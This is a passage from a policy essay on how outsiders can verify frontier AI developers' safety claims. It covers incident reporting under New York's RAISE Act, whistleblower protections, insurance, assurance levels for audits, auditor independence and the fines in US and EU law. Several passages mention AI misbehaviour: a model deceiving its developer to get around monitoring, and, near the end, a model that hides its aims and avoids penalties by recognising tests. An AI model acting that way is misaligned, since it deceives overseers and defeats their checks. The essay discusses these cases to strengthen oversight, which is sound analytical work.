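New York's rules leave developers similar discretion. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. A developer's easiest response to an embarrassing incident is therefore to decide that it doesn't meet the definition.

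New York will also keep incident reports confidential and, from 2028, publish only anonymous, combined information about them. This protects security details, but customers won't be able to tell which developers had incidents.

### Employees who know

A developer that lies about safety needs every employee who knows to stay silent. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of reporting the lie in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 64% if 50 people know and 10% if five do. An honest developer faces little of this risk because its employees have no lie to report. For a measure that requires no new technology, protecting whistleblowers therefore creates an unusually large difference in risk between dishonest and honest developers.

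SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. A developer can avoid protected reports by giving sensitive work to contractors. It can also tell fewer people about the work, which becomes easier as AI agents, which the law doesn't protect, do more of the research.

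SB 53 and a new law in Illinois both require large developers to provide an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. Brundage and colleagues would add rewards for people who expose stolen models or undisclosed computing power. Rewards could raise the 2%, though they would attract some false reports, which would slightly increase the burden on honest developers.

### Insurers and courts

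An insurer that covers the harm a model causes has a reason to charge unsafe developers more. Suppose an accident would cost 1,000, and the chance of one in a year is 1% for a safe developer and 10% for an unsafe one. The fair premiums are 10 and 100. If being believed safe is worth 100, the unsafe developer gains nothing by buying the policy for that purpose.

This works only if the insurer can tell safe developers from unsafe ones. If it can't, and one developer in five is unsafe, it has to charge everybody 28. Safe developers then pay almost three times their fair price, while unsafe ones pay much less than theirs. But the insurer loses money when it misjudges a developer, and it can refuse to sell a policy until it has inspected the company.

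In January 2026 this was still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues point to a draft standard from the AI Underwriting Company under which insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. They also want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from existing policies. Exclusions matter because the easiest way to imitate adequate coverage is to buy a policy that doesn't cover the accident people fear most, which a developer could do and still truthfully advertise that it was insured.

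Courts can make a developer pay after an accident, but only up to what it owns. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, though it preserves their existing rights. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California lawmakers had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

### The four assurance levels

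These remedies work better together because each covers some of the others' gaps. Brundage and colleagues combine most of them in four *AI Assurance Levels*, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; online access to the model and some internal information | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
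| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records and staff | The parts it samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and relevant records | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Nobody is using a completely new trick or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

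The paper calls the cost estimates in the last column highly uncertain. Even so, several million dollars is only about 1% of sales for a company that sells $500 million a year, so cost is probably not the main obstacle for the largest developers.

At level 1, an unsafe developer can pass the audit by lying to the auditor or not mentioning a dangerous system. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that the audited model is the one on sale, and interviews staff about how they really make decisions. These checks should expose sloppiness and selective reporting, but a developer can still hide things in whatever the auditor doesn't sample. At level 3, the developer would have to corrupt the monitoring itself or get several parties to collude. Level 4 is meant to withstand a rich and determined cheat, and the paper suggests it for purposes such as verifying an agreement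 between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice because, when they surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user. A few had early or privileged access, usually under confidential contracts and for a single assessment. They count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest level 1 audits. METR employees were among the paper's many contributors, but the grade is not a flattering one, since level 1 is the lowest of the four levels.

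The paper predicted that the methods for level 2 would be ready by mid-2026. But METR's later review of Anthropic's August report relied on the company's own account, so the review is closer to level 1.

Levels 3 and 4 depend on tools that don't yet work at the necessary scale. An auditor would need cryptographic records of how a developer trained each model, reliable accounts of all its computing power, and software that detects changes to a model or its safeguards. Level 4 also requires proof that nobody has tampered with the chips, which could mean taking some apart. A company would also have to open all its models and records to outsiders for years, and at level 3 someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. The paper estimated that, with heavy investment, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but it called both dates uncertain.

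### Auditors can be imitators too

Most people who receive a safety claim see only the auditor's opinion, and an auditor that defers to the company can write the same favourable report as an independent one. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors partly by who controls them. The scale runs from a company reviewing itself to an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by somebody else. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between, because the audited company pays a separate organisation to do them.

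Payment can bias an auditor even if the fee doesn't depend on the verdict, because the auditor may hope for more work. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A specialist AI auditor would find it hard to stay below those limits because so few companies build leading models.

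New York and Illinois both let the state charge large developers a share of the cost of running its AI law. A state could collect auditors' fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

Letting a developer choose its auditor can make favourable opinions misleading even when every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors give a favourable opinion to 90% of safe developers and 20% of unsafe ones. A favourable opinion then multiplies the odds that a developer is safe by 4.5. If a developer can consult three auditors and publish only the best opinion, and the auditors' mistakes are independent, 49% of unsafe developers will get a favourable opinion and the multiplier falls to about 2. With ten auditors it falls to about 1.1. Publicly recording every audit when it begins would solve most of the problem, because readers could see how many opinions were missing.

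Publication rights have a similar effect. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. They informally agreed that this review was only to protect confidential information, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that is now public. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information.

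The right matters even though OpenAI didn't use it, because readers can't assume they would have seen a worse conclusion. It also gives clients more power as auditors get deeper access, since more of the auditors' conclusions then depend on private information. An auditor at level 2 or above whose client kept this right might be able to publish very little without permission. METR volunteered these details even though they somewhat weakened its own authority, which a compliant auditor would have had little reason to do.

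Independence is also hard to maintain in such a small field. Many experts own shares in the companies they might audit, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit and require waiting periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction. The Decoder reported that their own institute, AVERI, has received donations from the AI Underwriting Company and from employees of leading AI companies. The donors may want more accountability, as Brundage says the employees do, but an AI insurer would also benefit if audits became normal.

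*Who Audits Whom* warns that an AI auditor may share blind spots with the system it audits if both use the same underlying model. Suppose the developer's own checks and the AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults escape both, but with a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. If they always miss the same faults, the auditor catches nothing that the developer's checks missed.

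### What the law requires

California and New York apply the main duties in their AI laws to developers with yearly sales above $500 million that train very large models. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with every new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must include the results of risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Neither state requires an audit, but New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

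Illinois was the first state to require audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the state's law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. If their models are among those that pose the greatest risks, they must also evaluate those models and report serious incidents to the AI Office. It is less clear whether they need an outside auditor, though Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that some people read the Act and its code of practice as implying that they do.

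| Law | Compulsory outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU | Disputed | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California and New York, these fines cover materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer follows its own framework. In the EU, Article 101 of the Act covers developers that give the Commission incorrect or misleading information. The American fines are very small for companies of this size, since one with annual sales of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than a day. If a regulator detects a quarter of them, a $1 million fine deters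 only false claims worth less than $250,000 to the developer.

Lawmakers had considered larger penalties. California cut its maximum from $10 million, and New York's original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

Both states also exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never looked for a danger may sincerely deny that it exists, but a court could still find the denial unreasonable.

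A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that penalties for false statements encourage companies to say nothing about catastrophic risk. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but it is less serious for the framework and the model reports, because a large developer can face the same fine for not publishing them. The developer can still keep those documents short and vague.

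Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's approach as a first step. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives the government some power to check. They also say the state needs better ways to assess models and fuller reports of serious incidents, without which the law depends more on trust than on verification.

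### Audits that become paperwork

Critics of compulsory audits expect them to produce documents instead of safety. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had an independent adviser and still missed the danger. Similarly, a financial auditor can follow every procedure and overlook fraud, while the public believes that an audit guarantees there is none.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that audits under Illinois's law confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. A careless developer can therefore pass honestly by writing an undemanding framework and following it. If the framework promises tests only "where appropriate", an auditor will struggle to find a violation. The developer also chooses the auditor and redacts the report before publishing it.

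Such an audit would still catch a company that promised a lot and did little. It also makes a demanding framework more believable, because breaking it becomes riskier. And since frameworks are public, customers can compare them. But the audit can't show that a framework was adequate.

Brundage and colleagues support audits but share the fear that they could become a box-ticking exercise. They want auditors to choose their own methods, widen an investigation when they find something odd, and assume the worst when a company withholds information without a good reason. They also propose an official body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. These changes would make a superficial audit harder to sell. They would also cost honest developers more, because auditors would sometimes investigate suspicions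 that turn out to be false.

A better audit still achieves little if developers face no consequences for failing. Suppose an outside test catches half of all false safety claims, and a developer that fails can try again. If the attempts are independent, an unsafe developer has a 94% chance of passing at least once in four tries, and each failure delays it only a little.

Without a test, a fine may have to be larger than many companies could pay. In the earlier calculation, a false claim worth 100 with a 5% chance of exposure called for a penalty of 2,000. If a test catches half of false claims and 5% of the rest are exposed later, a penalty of about 190 is enough. The fine also gives an unsafe developer a reason not to keep retaking the test.

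Commitments matter for the same reason. An if-then commitment depends on a test to trigger it, and the developer must not be able to quietly redesign that test after a bad result. The regulator has to be committed too, since it will sometimes need to fail a popular model from a powerful company. In Vaccari's model, a receiver that could check more evidence, but still not enough, ended up knowing less, so more checking isn't automatically better.

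An AI model can't pay a fine, so its developer has to bear the penalty. That gives the developer a reason to look harder for hidden aims in the model, but it doesn't directly change what the model gains by hiding them. The threat of losing the chance to operate might deter a model that cares about operating, but a model that can always recognise a test runs little risk of losing that chance.

New York is only now hiring people to check developers' reports. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November, about six weeks before the law takes effect. Until these offices have enough experts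 to question what developers send them, a developer will be able to submit a false report almost as easily as a true one.
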